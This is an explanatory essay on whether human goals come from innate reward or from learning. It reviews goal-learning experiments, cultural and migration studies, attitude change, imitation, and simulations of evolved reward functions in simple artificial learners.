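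The volunteers learned from the patterns, though less well than from points. Suppose someone values an option at 0.4 because she expects it to succeed 40% of the time. If the goal pattern counts as a reward of 1, seeing it produces a prediction error of 0.6, which raises the option's value. A different pattern can serve as the reward on the next trial, so each pattern needs to be rewarding for only a few seconds, while the option's value carries over between trials.

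The researchers also scanned the volunteers' brains and analysed scans from 28 of them. Reaching a goal pattern produced reliable reward-like signals in dopamine circuits. Molinaro and Collins's *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems* adds that these signals were more reliable in volunteers whose prefrontal cortex was more active when they registered which pattern was the goal. It also notes that in one part of the striatum, the prediction error signal for goal patterns was not statistically significant, although a comparison across the whole brain found no difference between patterns and points. With only 28 people, neither of these last two results is much evidence about whether patterns and points produce equally strong signals. The scans measure changes in blood flow, so they can't show that dopamine neurons produced the signals.

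It is also unclear how much of what researchers call a reward signal reflects reward. In most experiments on choice, people are asked to pick the best option, so the most rewarding option is also the one that fits the task. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) sometimes asked people to pick the worst option instead. How well an option fitted the task explained both choices and brain activity better than how rewarding it was. But they also found separate signals of expected reward, so adopting a goal doesn't seem to stop the brain from valuing options in other ways.

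### Why points work better

Molinaro and Collins ran two online experiments with students to find out why people learn less well from new goals than from points. Each student had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks a correct answer brought up "+1", and in others it brought up a goal pattern. The students also pressed a separate key to "collect" each success, which showed whether they had recognised it.

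| Share of correct answers | Points | Goal patterns |
|---|---|---|
| New patterns on every trial (90 students) | 79% | 65% |
| The same two patterns throughout (93 students) | 79% | 76% |

Guessing would give 33%, so the students learned a lot even from patterns they saw only once. (The published test for the first experiment implies 82 students, not 90, but the gap there is far too large for this to matter.)

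Forgetting which pattern was the goal seems to explain little of why students learned less from patterns than from points, since they rarely made mistakes when they collected their successes. When the patterns stayed the same, students collected goal patterns as accurately as points but still learned slightly less from them.

Memory load explains more of the gap. Someone who has to keep a new goal in mind has less capacity left to remember which key goes with the carrot. When the patterns stayed the same throughout, the gap shrank from 14 percentage points to 3. Students who did better on a separate test of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time, also tended to learn faster, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.47.

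The patterns may also have been less rewarding than points. On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated getting a goal pattern at about 3.5 and getting a point at about 3.7. Slower learning and a weaker reward both hold people back, but they have different effects in the long run. In this made-up example, the learner normally corrects half the error each time:

| Value of the correct key after | 1 success | 3 successes | 10 successes |
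|---|---|---|---|
| Points (reward of 1) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Slower learning (corrects only 30% of the error) | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Weaker reward (0.7 instead of 1) | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

A slow learner almost catches up, but a learner with a weaker reward never does. When the patterns changed on every trial, a model with slower learning fitted the students' choices only a little better than one with a weaker reward, so both remain plausible. When the patterns stayed the same, the weaker-reward model fitted best. In that model, a goal pattern was worth 0.94 of a point on average, but the plausible range of 0.69 to 1.21 includes 1, which would mean that a goal pattern was worth as much as a point.

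The students received course credit for their time, so they presumably couldn't exchange points for anything. The experiments therefore compared a familiar symbol of success, the point, with an unfamiliar one, the goal pattern, and neither was an innate reward. Students in the second experiment liked the two patterns equally before the instructions, but by the end they liked the goal pattern more by 0.65 points on a five-point scale. This could be ordinary learning, since the goal pattern had appeared with success well over a hundred times.

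### Simple rules for complicated goals

Goals in daily life can rarely be captured in a single picture. Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that people reduce a complicated goal to a simple rule for recognising success. A chess novice may begin by remembering particular winning positions and end up with a rule such as "control the centre". Until she has a rule, she must hold the goal in working memory and compare each outcome with it. With enough practice, she can store the rule in long-term memory and apply it with little effort, so she can concentrate on her moves.

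In an experiment that varied the number of goals, the 54 students in the analysis worked with one to four pairs of patterns in a block. Every trial began with a reminder of which pattern was the goal, so students didn't have to remember the whole set. They still learned less as the number of pairs rose, and even with a single pair they learned less than they did from points.

More goals might simply have caused more confusion, so the next experiment, with 51 students in the analysis, used the same eight figures in every block with goals. The figures differed in shape, colour and whether they were filled in. In the easy blocks, one feature was enough to identify the goals. For example, every filled figure might be a goal. In the hard blocks, the goals might be a filled orange cross, a filled green circle, an empty orange circle and an empty green cross. No single feature identifies these goals,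 because they include only half of the orange figures, half of the crosses and half of the filled figures.

The students saw each goal equally often in both kinds of block, but they learned the correct keys better in the easy blocks. The average advantage was about 0.46 of its standard deviation across students. If the advantage followed a bell curve, roughly a third of the students did no better in the easy blocks, though some of the variation between students will be due to chance.

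Students also made more mistakes recognising goals in the hard blocks. Molinaro and Collins discount this as an explanation because students whose recognition differed more between blocks didn't differ significantly more in learning. With only 51 students, they could have missed a modest link. Their control experiments are better evidence for a stored rule. Showing the same goals more often didn't help when there were too many to keep in mind, and students learned less well when a pattern was a goal on one trial and not on another.

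Students who collected successes faster also learned better, as we would expect if a stored rule saves effort. But students who already know the right keys expect to succeed, and may collect successes faster for that reason. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that they can't tell which causes which.

They link their idea to what philosophers call value capture, in which people pursue a simple measure at the expense of the richer thing it stood for. A woman who takes up walking for her health, for example, may end up pacing her kitchen at midnight to reach 10,000 steps. If compression produces such goals, she wants 10,000 steps partly because the number is easy to remember and check, which has nothing to do with her innate drives. Nobody has yet shown this for goals that people set themselves, as the experiments used only simple goals that participants were told to pursue.

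### Children who take the long way round

Children at play come closer to choosing their own goals. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) describes experiments by the psychologists Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz. Children fetched things in a room efficiently when asked to, but when the experimenters asked for the same task in a playful way, they added unnecessary steps, such as following patterns on the floor.

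The longer route makes sense if following the pattern has become a goal. Suppose that fetching a toy is worth 10 to a child, minus 2 for walking straight to it or 5 for following a spiral on the floor. The straight route is better, by 8 to 5. But if she has decided that she must stay on the spiral, and doing so is worth 4 to her, the long route is worth 10 + 4 − 5 = 9, compared with 8 for the straight one.

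The children in both conditions presumably had much the same innate drives, so a few words from an adult were enough to change what they tried to do. But the adult had asked them to play, and some may have followed the pattern to please her. A drive for play or novelty could also be innate, as Byrnes thinks fun is. Such a drive could explain why children invent needless challenges, but not why a child chooses to follow the spiral rather than, say, hop on one leg.

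### How something neutral becomes an end

If goals like these last, people may come to value new things for their own sake. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, asks how this happens. He uses "reward function" more broadly than Byrnes does, to cover everything a person values as an end rather than as a means to something else, whether that value is innate or learned.

Rigoli describes two ways people acquire new ends. In conditioned reinforcement, something neutral becomes valuable because it has repeatedly come with a reward. People can also learn such associations by watching what happens to others. In imitative incentive learning, a person adopts an end that someone else pursues. Rigoli suggests that conditioned reinforcement evolved because it simplifies decisions, and imitative incentive learning because it helps people learn from each other and cooperate.

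His main evidence for conditioned reinforcement comes from rats. Researchers show a rat a visual cue just before it gets food, then give it a lever that produces the cue without the food. The rat presses the lever repeatedly, but it might do so only because it expects food. To test this, Parkinson and colleagues (2005) taught rats that the cue went with sugar water, then gave them sugar water together with a chemical that made them sick. The rats no longer had reason to want the sugar water, but they still pressed the lever for the cue.

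Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself. The result does make it unlikely that the rats were pressing for sugar. But a value stored from earlier rewards would produce the same behaviour, since getting sick from sugar would not change that value until the rats met the cue again. Without further rewards, the stored value would wear off, as an innate starting estimate does, whereas a cue that had become a reward would keep its value. To tell the difference, researchers would have to test whether rats still work for the cue after hundreds of presentations without food.

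Learning also affects innate rewards. The rats that were short of sodium, for example, worked no harder for salt until they had tasted it in that state. In a 1992 experiment by Balleine, rats trained to press a lever for food while hungry pressed it just as often when full, and slowed down only after they had eaten the food while full.

Conditioned reinforcement gives innate reward a large role, because the chain of learned rewards has to begin with an innate one, such as food. Imitation may not need an innate reward to start it. A boy could start collecting stamps because his sister does, before getting anything pleasant from it. Byrnes would reply that the boy copies her because he admires her and wants her approval.

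### Why participants took up the goals

No gene specifies a pattern that a volunteer has never seen before, so the experiments show that the brain can learn from goals that are not part of the innate reward function. They are also a small example of the second half of the two-way test. Each volunteer's reward function stayed the same when the instructions changed, but the specific goal changed completely within seconds. The broad goal of doing well at the task stayed the same throughout.

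The experiments don't show why people adopted the goals. Rigoli points out that someone who follows instructions in a psychology experiment may not value the task. She may want to feel capable, avoid boredom, win the experimenter's admiration or simply comply. She may also have come for money or course credit. Byrnes could treat the goal pattern as a sign that she is doing what the experimenter wants, which Approval Reward would make pleasant. Someone who believes all desires come from innate reward could say much the same, so the results don't refute even that claim.

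In a task described in the Psychonomic Society's *Through the Goal Post*, people had two goals of different difficulty. In one version, they still gave priority to the harder goal even when reaching just one goal earned the full payment, so money is unlikely to fully explain their choice. They may have enjoyed the challenge or wanted to look competent.

People may also have learned from the patterns without being rewarded by them. A student who sees the goal pattern after pressing J for a carrot can simply memorize "J for carrot". The link with working memory suggests that some of the learning happened this way. The brain scans are better evidence that reward circuits were involved, but pride at being right could also produce a reward signal.

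The earlier accounts made different predictions about a volunteer who agrees to collect worthless tokens. The quick learning fits Juechems and Summerfield's view that a new goal is rewarding as soon as someone accepts it. The gradual rise in students' liking for the goal pattern fits Ainslie's view that interest builds over time, although repeated pairing with success would also explain it. Byrnes's prediction that the effect should depend on wanting to please the experimenter is untested, because nobody varied how much participants wanted to do so. Experiments that tell participants which goal to pursue also can't test Gershman's theory that people choose goals they expect to turn out better than their current estimates.

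*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes that the brain values things in substantially different ways when choosing a goal and when pursuing one. An experiment described in Molinaro and Collins's review fits this idea. People planned a route to one of two equally distant targets, and a disruption then moved them closer to the other. Switching would have been quicker, but they typically kept to their original target. They had no reason to prefer it at the start, so choosing it seems to have made them favor it, though some may just have wanted to avoid making a new plan. If people do value things differently once they are pursuing a goal, we can infer little about why they choose goals from the finding that they learn from assigned ones.

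### An experiment that varies the motives

A better experiment would let people choose their own goals, vary the reasons to pursue them and continue for months. In a partial precedent, Campos-Mercade, Thiemann and Wengström (2025, *Performance Incentives in Education*) offered university students money for achieving specific course grades. The incentives made performance worse, especially among weaker students with high assigned goals. Letting students choose their own goals reduced the harm but didn't remove it. Assigned and chosen goals can therefore have different effects, and payment does not always strengthen a goal.

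Suppose 1,200 adults each choose a project for the coming year, such as learning Welsh or restoring a bicycle. Researchers would randomly assign them to eight groups of 150, covering every combination of three conditions. Half of the participants would show their progress each week to someone they admire, and the others would keep it private. Half would get lessons that regularly introduced something new, and the others would get equally useful but predictable lessons. Half would receive £5 for each week in which they made progress, and the others would receive £5 a week regardless. An additional group would work on projects assigned by the researchers, copied from those other participants had chosen.

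After three months, the researchers would withdraw the audience, the novelty or the payment from a random half of those who had it, then follow everyone for another six months. If about half the participants were still pursuing their project at the end, comparing the 300 people who had lost their audience with the 300 who had kept it could reliably detect a difference of about 11 percentage points, but detecting a smaller difference would require more participants.

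People can still imagine an audience after the real one is removed, so before participants chose a project, the researchers would have to ask them whose approval mattered to them and measure how strongly they responded to a stranger's praise. Approval Reward predicts that those who respond most strongly will be the most likely to give up once they lose their audience. People should also stick with a private project longer if their friends would admire it, as with the people who save in secret.

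Some people would probably carry on no matter what the researchers took away. They might have come to value the outcome in itself, or they might just have formed a habit. Researchers could help to tell which by offering them an easier way to reach the same outcome. Someone who wants to speak Welsh should switch to a better course, but someone acting out of habit may keep opening the old one.

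## Evidence from culture, migration and imitation

Children adopt goals from the people around them, such as which god to please, how many children to have and what work to be proud of. These goals may last all their lives, whereas laboratory volunteers adopt a goal for an hour. If babies in Lagos and Kyoto start out with much the same innate drives, comparing the adults they become approximates the second half of the two-way test, in which the reward function stays fixed and something else changes. Nobody has measured the drives of whole populations, so their similarity is an assumption, which studies of migrants partly test.

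### How one set of drives could lead to many ways of life

In figures the Pew Research Center published in 2018, 98% of Ethiopians said religion was very important in their lives, compared with 3% of people in China. The question probably exaggerates the gap, because many Chinese people who burn incense for their ancestors don't call that religion. Even so, pleasing God seems to be a central aim for most Ethiopians but few Chinese people.

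Innate reward could still matter a lot despite such differences. Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, describes how people with the same innate rewards could end up with opposite aims. In his model, everyone has much the same basic values, such as food, affection and the esteem of others. The brain works out which general aim would best satisfy these values across the situations a person expects to face, and the person then pursues that aim as an end in itself.

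Rigoli's example is Alexander the Great, who has to choose between conquest, philosophy and luxury. The table gives the chance that each aim will bring him something innately rewarding. On the battlefield, for example, a conqueror charges and wins his soldiers' admiration, while a philosopher runs away and feels ashamed.

| Situation | Conquest | Philosophy | Luxury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
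| Palace | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Public square | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If Alexander expects to be in each situation equally often, the averages are 0.73 for conquest and 0.37 for each of the others, so he chooses conquest. From then on, he pursues it even in the palace, where drinking would be more rewarding than talking the nobles into another war.

Suppose the same man grows up instead in a peaceful city where people admire philosophers and find military parades vulgar. He divides his time between the palace and the square. In the square, conquest now has a 0.1 chance of bringing reward and philosophy a 0.9 chance. The averages become 0.25 for conquest, 0.65 for philosophy and 0.45 for luxury, so he becomes a philosopher. The same wish for esteem leads him to a completely different life in each city.

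So even someone who believes that all desires come from innate reward can accept that cultures differ enormously. The model is only a theory, though, and its numbers are invented. It also doesn't easily explain another of Rigoli's examples, Anthony of Egypt, who spent most of his life alone in the desert to be closer to God. He gave up most of the basic values on Rigoli's list, so he raises the same problem as the monk who may want God's approval. Rigoli and Lennon (2025) propose more generally in *Cultural Incentive Learning* that a society's structure affects its members' values through what they learn from their culture.

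### The daughters of immigrants

Comparisons between countries mix the effects of culture with those of wages, laws and childcare prices. Fernández and Fogli (2009), in *Culture*, avoided much of this problem by studying American women whose parents had immigrated. These women all lived in the United States, so economic conditions in their parents' country could not directly affect whether they took a job, but what people there believed and wanted still might.

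For each American woman, the researchers looked up how many women had worked in the country her family came from, and how many children women there had typically had. These figures helped predict how much she worked and how many children she had, even after the researchers accounted for her education and her husband's characteristics. An earlier version, Fernández and Fogli (2005), reports that the link was stronger for ethnic groups that tended to live in the same neighbourhoods.

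The link is stronger in close-knit groups, which counts against the idea that the women inherited different drives, because a woman's genes don't depend on her neighbours. However, families who care most about tradition may choose such neighbourhoods. In later research on immigrants' daughters, surveyed between 1995 and 2011, the daughters' fertility and paid work followed the pattern of their mother's country more closely than that of their father's. A daughter gets about half her genes from each parent, so a purely genetic explanation would predict roughly equal links to the two countries. If girls learn what women do by watching their mothers, that would explain the stronger link to the mother's country.

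Immigrants' daughters also moved a long way towards the habits of other American women. Byrnes would expect this, since he thinks people keep learning from whatever is rewarding where they live now. He could also explain the differences that remained. A woman whose relatives want her to have a third child gets more approval for having one, and she has more such relatives nearby if her ethnic group lives together. Millidge could say that she hears large families praised more often. The studies show that culture affects how many children women have, but not whether it does so through reward.

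These studies also measure a fairly specific goal. A woman's ancestral country helps predict whether she has two children or four, but it doesn't explain why most people in both countries want children at all.

### How opinion on same-sex marriage changed

Opinion can also change within one country too quickly for genes or innate drives to have changed. In the United States, support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, then fell to 65% by May 2026 (Gallup, 2026). The overall rise is still one of the largest changes in opinion that pollsters have recorded. Byrnes cites the change as evidence that adults relearn what they value, though he overstates it when he writes that almost everybody used to oppose same-sex marriage and almost nobody does now.

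The rise in support for same-sex marriage supports Byrnes's point only if it came from people changing their minds rather than from young people replacing old ones. Comparing the same age group in different years can mislead, because the group's members change. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same Sex Marriage* (2021) reports that support among Americans aged 18 to 34 rose from 47% in 2006 to 71% in 2014. Those aged 18 to 25 in 2014, who cover nearly half of that age range, had been too young to be in the group in 2006.

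Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, separated the two causes using a survey that had asked almost 40,000 Americans about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex. The share who answered "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. To estimate how much people changing their minds contributed, they took the estimated yearly rise in approval among people born at the same time and multiplied it by the length of the period. To estimate the contribution of later generations replacing earlier ones, they took the estimated rise in approval with each later year of birth and multiplied it by the change in the average birth year of the people surveyed.

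| Period | Change within generations (percentage points) | Change from new generations (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

The rows don't add up exactly because the researchers fitted a separate straight line to each period. Over the whole period, changes within generations accounted for 58% of the rise and new generations for 37%. After 2002, changes within generations accounted for 79%. Each round of the survey sampled different people, so it didn't track individuals as they changed their minds, but deaths and immigration are unlikely to explain so large a shift. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* reports that support for same-sex marriage rose from 20% to 49% after 2004 even among people born between 1928 and 1945.

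Older adults can therefore change a moral view they have held for decades, but same-sex marriage is a very unusual case. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, examined hundreds of survey questions that Americans had answered repeatedly, and found that no other attitude had changed as much or as quickly. By contrast, the share who thought a poor woman who couldn't afford more children should be able to have a legal abortion was 49% in 1972 and 44% in 2016. Kranjac and Wagmiller cite an analysis of many attitudes in which most change came from new generations, though views of gay people were an exception. On most questions, then, people seem to keep the views they formed early, which supports Byrnes's opponents in the debate about childhood learning. Byrnes could reply that an opinion about abortion law rarely has consequences for the person who holds it, so there is little to learn from.

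Rosenfeld thinks this attitude changed partly because far more gay people came out to their friends and relatives in the 1990s. Suppose a father opposes same-sex marriage until his daughter tells him she is gay. He still has the broad goal of wanting her to be happy, but his world model has changed because he has learned that his opinion stands in the way. It is hard to prove that coming out changes attitudes, because gay people may choose to come out to those they already expect to be accepting.

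Social approval could also have contributed to the rise in support for same-sex marriage, since people had more to gain by agreeing as more of their friends came to support it. The recent fall in support might fit this explanation better than one based on contact with gay people, because people haven't stopped having gay relatives. But nobody has shown what caused the fall. An opinion about whom other people may marry is also quite different from a goal that someone organises their life around.

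### Do people copy because it is rewarding?

All these differences between groups depend on people learning from each other. Byrnes thinks that people imitate others because they want to, for two different reasons. A hungry woman who sees someone take an apple from a cupboard learns how to get something she already wants. A boy who admires the popular pupils at school may start to want a skateboard simply because they have them. Only the boy acquires a new goal, which comes from an innate social drive.

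A reader objected that children may absorb much of their culture just by living in it, as infants learn that things continue to exist when out of sight (object permanence) without first deciding that this would be useful to know. Byrnes doubted that culture teaches object permanence, since newly hatched chicks show signs of it without having met another animal. He also argued that kindness differs from a fact about objects. People in every society are aware that they could be mean, he said, so they have to choose whether to be kind, and they choose according to what they want.

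His answer works for kindness because everyone knows the alternative. But a girl in a remote farming village can't want to be a surveyor if she has never heard of one, just as the father needed to know what a university was. Her not knowing about surveyors doesn't explain why she wants the best goats in the village.

Experiments on children's copying seem at first to support the objection. In *The Hidden Structure of Overimitation* (Lyons, Young and Keil, 2007), an adult showed preschool children how to get a toy out of a puzzle box and included pointless steps, such as tapping the box with a wand. The children had already practised spotting unnecessary actions and been praised for it. They still copied the pointless steps, even when they thought the experiment was over, and even after an adult had told them to leave out anything unnecessary. A wish to please the adult can't easily explain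 this copying.

But the children may have misunderstood the box. Lyons and colleagues concluded that children who watch an adult act deliberately on an unfamiliar object tend to assume that each action helps make it work. When the pointless step involved an object that wasn't connected to the box, children copied it much less. On this interpretation, the children acquired a false belief about how to reach a toy they already wanted, not a new goal.

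Children's copying also depends on how the adult behaves. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, describes research in which young children from very different cultures copied every step if the adult had first made eye contact or called them by name. Without such signals, children copied only the steps that mattered, as chimpanzees do. The signals might make a child want to join in with the adult, as Byrnes would expect, or they might lead her to think the task is worth learning.

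Carruthers thinks people are born with a tendency to copy those with high status. People may not know whether a great hunter succeeds because of his bow, his walk or his preparations, so it makes sense to copy all three. The tendency is broad enough that people buy the clothes athletes wear. Carruthers's proposal resembles Byrnes's account of the boy and the skateboard, but a tendency to copy could work without making copying feel good.

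### Learning to like chilli

Chilli is a clearer case of a new want, because it is unpleasant at first. Its active ingredient sets off nerve cells that normally respond to painful heat, yet hundreds of millions of people like it. In *The Nature and Acquisition of a Preference for Chili Pepper by Humans* (1980), the psychologists Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller studied how this happens, partly in a Mexican village. Children there saw older people enjoy chilli every day and came to like it themselves, although nobody forced them to eat it. The village's dogs and pigs regularly ate scraps containing chilli but didn't come to prefer it.

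If the simplest reward explanation were right, and people came to like chilli just because it came with nourishing food, the pigs should have learned to like it too. Something about human social life or thinking must explain the difference.

Approval might explain why people eat chilli. Suppose the burn is worth −1 to a girl and her older brothers' admiration is worth 2. Chilli then adds 1 to a meal with her brothers and takes 1 away from a meal on her own, so she should leave it out when she eats alone. But many adults eat chilli alone. Byrnes could say that they imagine someone being impressed, but that seems a strained explanation for an ordinary lunch. People who like chilli also commonly say that they enjoy the burn, so its value seems to have changed from negative to positive.

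Rozin suggested that people enjoy the burn of chilli because their body reacts as if to danger while they know they are safe, as on a rollercoaster. If so, approval may get a child to try chilli, but enjoyment of the burn may keep her eating it. Her belief that the burn is harmless would then have changed how it feels.

### When believing that something is good makes it feel good

Carruthers thinks beliefs have this power in general. In *A Domain-General Adaptation for Tribal Value-Acquisition*, he argues that people who come to believe something is good start to feel that it is, before it has brought them any reward. Wine tastes better to people who think it is expensive, and activity in the brain's reward circuits changes along with their ratings. Clean air smells unpleasant to people who expect body odour. In one study, children who heard "Squarefaces are good, Thinfaces are bad" formed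 matching attitudes to these invented groups. Showing children the groups together with pleasant or unpleasant things did not have this effect, although ordinary reward learning should have produced it.

A belief could change a person's estimate of a reward, or it could also change the reward itself. Suppose a glass of wine would normally bring a woman a reward of 4, but a friend's praise leads her to value it at 8. If the praise changes only her estimate, its effect wears off, as that of an innate starting estimate would, and she ends up valuing the wine at 4. But if the praise also raises the reward she gets from drinking to 6, her estimate settles at 6. The studies of taste suggest that beliefs can change the reward itself, so a value that came from a belief could last as long as the belief did.

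Carruthers gives an evolutionary explanation. He argues that for most of human history people lived in small groups whose members shared the same tastes and rules. Anyone who didn't share them risked ridicule or exile, so it helped to adopt them quickly and sincerely. Young children learn rules and protest when others break them, and he thinks they do so too quickly and reliably for reward learning to explain it. On this account, approval and disapproval strengthen values that the child already has.

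Carruthers's most surprising evidence comes from choices that people only believed they had made. In one experiment, participants pressed a button after a flash on a screen. The experimenters then told them that they had subliminally chosen, say, Paris over London as a holiday destination. Afterwards, they valued Paris more highly, though no admired person had recommended it to them. Carruthers suggests that they took their supposed choice as a sign that Paris was better, and that this belief changed how they felt. Infants in their second year also come to prefer things they believe they have chosen. Carruthers acknowledges that his explanation of these results is untested.

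If he is right, some desires don't come from innate reward, and the total claim is false. The outsized claim might still be true, because a child has to decide whom to believe about what is good, and innate social drives may make her trust the people she admires. The experiments also concern wine, smells and holidays, and nobody has shown that a belief can give someone a lifelong ambition in the same way.

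### Copying from people one dislikes

As with Millidge's account, it would help to know whether people adopt goals from those they don't admire. Byrnes wouldn't expect a boy who despises his cousin to start wanting what the cousin wants. In Carruthers's account, the boy might, because seeing anyone choose one thing over another can suggest that the chosen thing is better. This would be a useful test only if the goal didn't serve something the boy already wanted. If he got a warmer coat like his cousin's, for example, that would show only that he dislikes being cold.

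Researchers could also tell volunteers that most people in an unnamed town prefer one of two equally attractive patterns, then have the volunteers choose between the patterns in private a month later. A lasting preference for the town's choice would be hard to explain as a wish for approval, unless the volunteers were still imagining what the experimenter would think.

People who find social contact less rewarding provide another test. Byrnes's account implies that they should take up fewer of the goals their culture admires. Carruthers's account implies that they should learn these goals about as quickly as other people do but hold them less firmly, since approval strengthens values only later. A fair comparison would have to be between people with equal contact with their culture, because those who avoid company also hear less about what others value.

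Some researchers think that autistic people find social contact less rewarding, though others dispute this. Experiments on copying have produced conflicting results. Marsh and colleagues (2013) found that autistic children copied pointless steps less often than other children, while Nielsen and colleagues (2013) found that they copied them about as often. Even consistent results would be of limited use here, since the experiments test how children open boxes, which is very different from choosing goals in life.

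### Whether broad goals recur everywhere

Surveys find a good deal of agreement about broad values. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures*, compared rankings of ten kinds of value among teachers from 56 countries, students from 54 and more representative samples from 13. In most countries, people ranked kindness to those close to them, independence and concern for everyone's welfare near the top, and power, tradition and excitement near the bottom.

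This is weaker evidence for common drives than it seems. Shalom Schwartz derived his list from needs he thought all humans share, such as the need to cooperate, so the survey was almost certain to find broad goals people everywhere recognise. People may also report what they think they should want. Few tell a researcher that power is their guiding principle, though Byrnes considers the wish for status one of the strongest human motives.

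Some values also resist changes in culture. Downey's *Sexual morality* shows that opposition to same-sex relations in the United States fell by almost 50 percentage points in 30 years, while disapproval of extramarital sex barely changed in more than 50 years. Innate jealousy could explain this steady disapproval, but so could the fact that affairs still break a promise, which nearly every culture condemns.

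Experiments with groups provide the best evidence that a broad tendency can attach itself to arbitrary objects. Researchers assign people to a group at random, sometimes marking it only with green T-shirts. People immediately favour their own group when they share out money, and five-year-olds show a similar bias. Carruthers cites a study in which people whose reward circuits responded more strongly to the good fortune of unknown group members also gave those members more. The broad goal of supporting one's own side seems to exist before the experiment, and the experimenter determines which side that is. But even five-year-olds have spent years in families, playgroups and teams, so they may have learned this goal rather than been born with it.

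It is well established that culture influences specific goals, at least in religion, family size and work. It is plausible that broad goals recur across cultures, and there is some support for this, but part of the pattern comes from how researchers define and measure those goals. Even if broad goals do recur, that wouldn't show that innate reward is the cause. People everywhere need help to raise children and survive illness, so every society has reason to teach its members to value a good reputation, whether or not they have an innate drive for approval.

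## Simulations and artificial learners

Researchers can change an artificial learner's reward function by editing a few lines of code, then train it again from the same starting point, which they can't do with a child. They can also keep the reward function the same and change the environment. These experiments separate the effects of reward and environment much more cleanly than studies of people can, but the learners are far simpler than people.

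### Inherited judgements of what is good

*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes simulated creatures that lived on a grid with plants to eat, predators, walls, and trees to hide in. Those that ate enough had offspring, and those that starved or met a predator died. Each creature inherited two small neural networks. The evaluation network rated how good the creature's situation was and stayed the same for life. The action network determined its moves and changed with experience, making the creature more likely to repeat moves that led to a higher rating.

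Suppose a creature is born with a tendency to rate being near plants highly. A step towards a plant raises its rating from 0.5 to 0.6, so it learns to walk towards plants. A creature born with the opposite tendency learns to avoid plants just as well, and starves. Natural selection can therefore shape what creatures pursue without specifying a route to food. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that this inborn system for judging actions has to evolve along with the behaviour it judges.

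The evaluation network is closer to a value function, V, than to a reward function, r. If r is 0 and γ is 1, the prediction error becomes δ = V(next state) − V(current state), which is the change in rating that these creatures learned from. An innate starting estimate of V normally loses its influence as reward corrects it, but nothing could correct the V that these creatures inherited.

Ackley and Littman found that evolution and learning together kept populations alive better than either did alone, but they published no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt their simulated world and ran each kind of creature 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps. They also tried creatures that used short lists of rules instead of neural networks.

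| Average steps before the population died out or time ran out | Neural networks | Lists of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Neither (fixed random networks) | 905 | not tested |

Combining evolution with learning again worked best, but it extended the neural creatures' survival by only about 60 steps over learning alone, and some of that gain may have come from inherited behaviour instead of inherited ratings. Switching from networks to rules added about 200 steps. The form of the learner therefore affected survival more than inheritance did, at least over such a short time. However, survival doesn't measure what a creature is trying to do.

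Over millions of steps, Ackley and Littman saw creatures that had to learn to approach plants give rise to descendants that approached them from birth. When this inborn behaviour was good enough, creatures with bad evaluation networks survived too, because they hardly depended on what they learned. This supports Christiano's view that there is no reason for selection to work through reward alone. But the creatures' genes specified every connection in a tiny network, so the simulation doesn't weaken Turner's argument that human genes can't specify the connections for a learned concept such as death.

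### Why the best reward isn't fitness

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked which reward function evolution should favour. They defined the best one as the function that gives a particular learner the highest average fitness across the environments it might be placed in. To find it, they tested thousands of reward functions on the same learner.

In one experiment, the learner lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty learner couldn't eat. Many of the 3,240 reward functions they tried produced more fitness than the best one that depended on hunger alone. The best of all gave these rewards on each step:

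| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry learner that drinks therefore gains 0.04 per step. Its thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step, so the relief lasts about ten steps on average and is worth roughly 0.4 in total. That is enough to attract the learner to the water long before it learns that drinking makes eating possible. If the gain were 0.4 per step, a drink would be worth about 4, far more than the 0.5 it usually gets for a meal, and the learner might never leave the water. Singh and colleagues found reward functions that kept learners from being thirsty but left them eating too little.

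In another experiment, the food was in boxes, but every box was empty for the first 10,000 steps of a learner's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box slightly rewarding in itself. Learners with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they could get food as soon as it appeared. Learners rewarded only for eating still had to learn to open the boxes. Children's play might have evolved for a similar reason, which would fit Byrnes's view that fun is innate.

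If these learners had lived forever, the ordinary reward for eating would probably have been enough, since their learning method eventually finds the best behaviour. Rewards for drinking and for opening boxes helped because the learners' lives were short. This is a good reason to expect humans to have drives for things that only tend to lead to survival or children, and it supports Byrnes's point that the reward function differs from fitness.

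The experiments also separate broad goals from specific ones. Every learner with the best reward function sought both food and water, but each learned to walk between whichever two corners held them in its own world. But Singh and colleagues searched only over reward functions. The learners started with estimates close to zero and no preference for any move, so we can't tell from the experiments whether a good innate prior would have worked as well as a good reward.

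### Drives found by search, and a button that satisfies them

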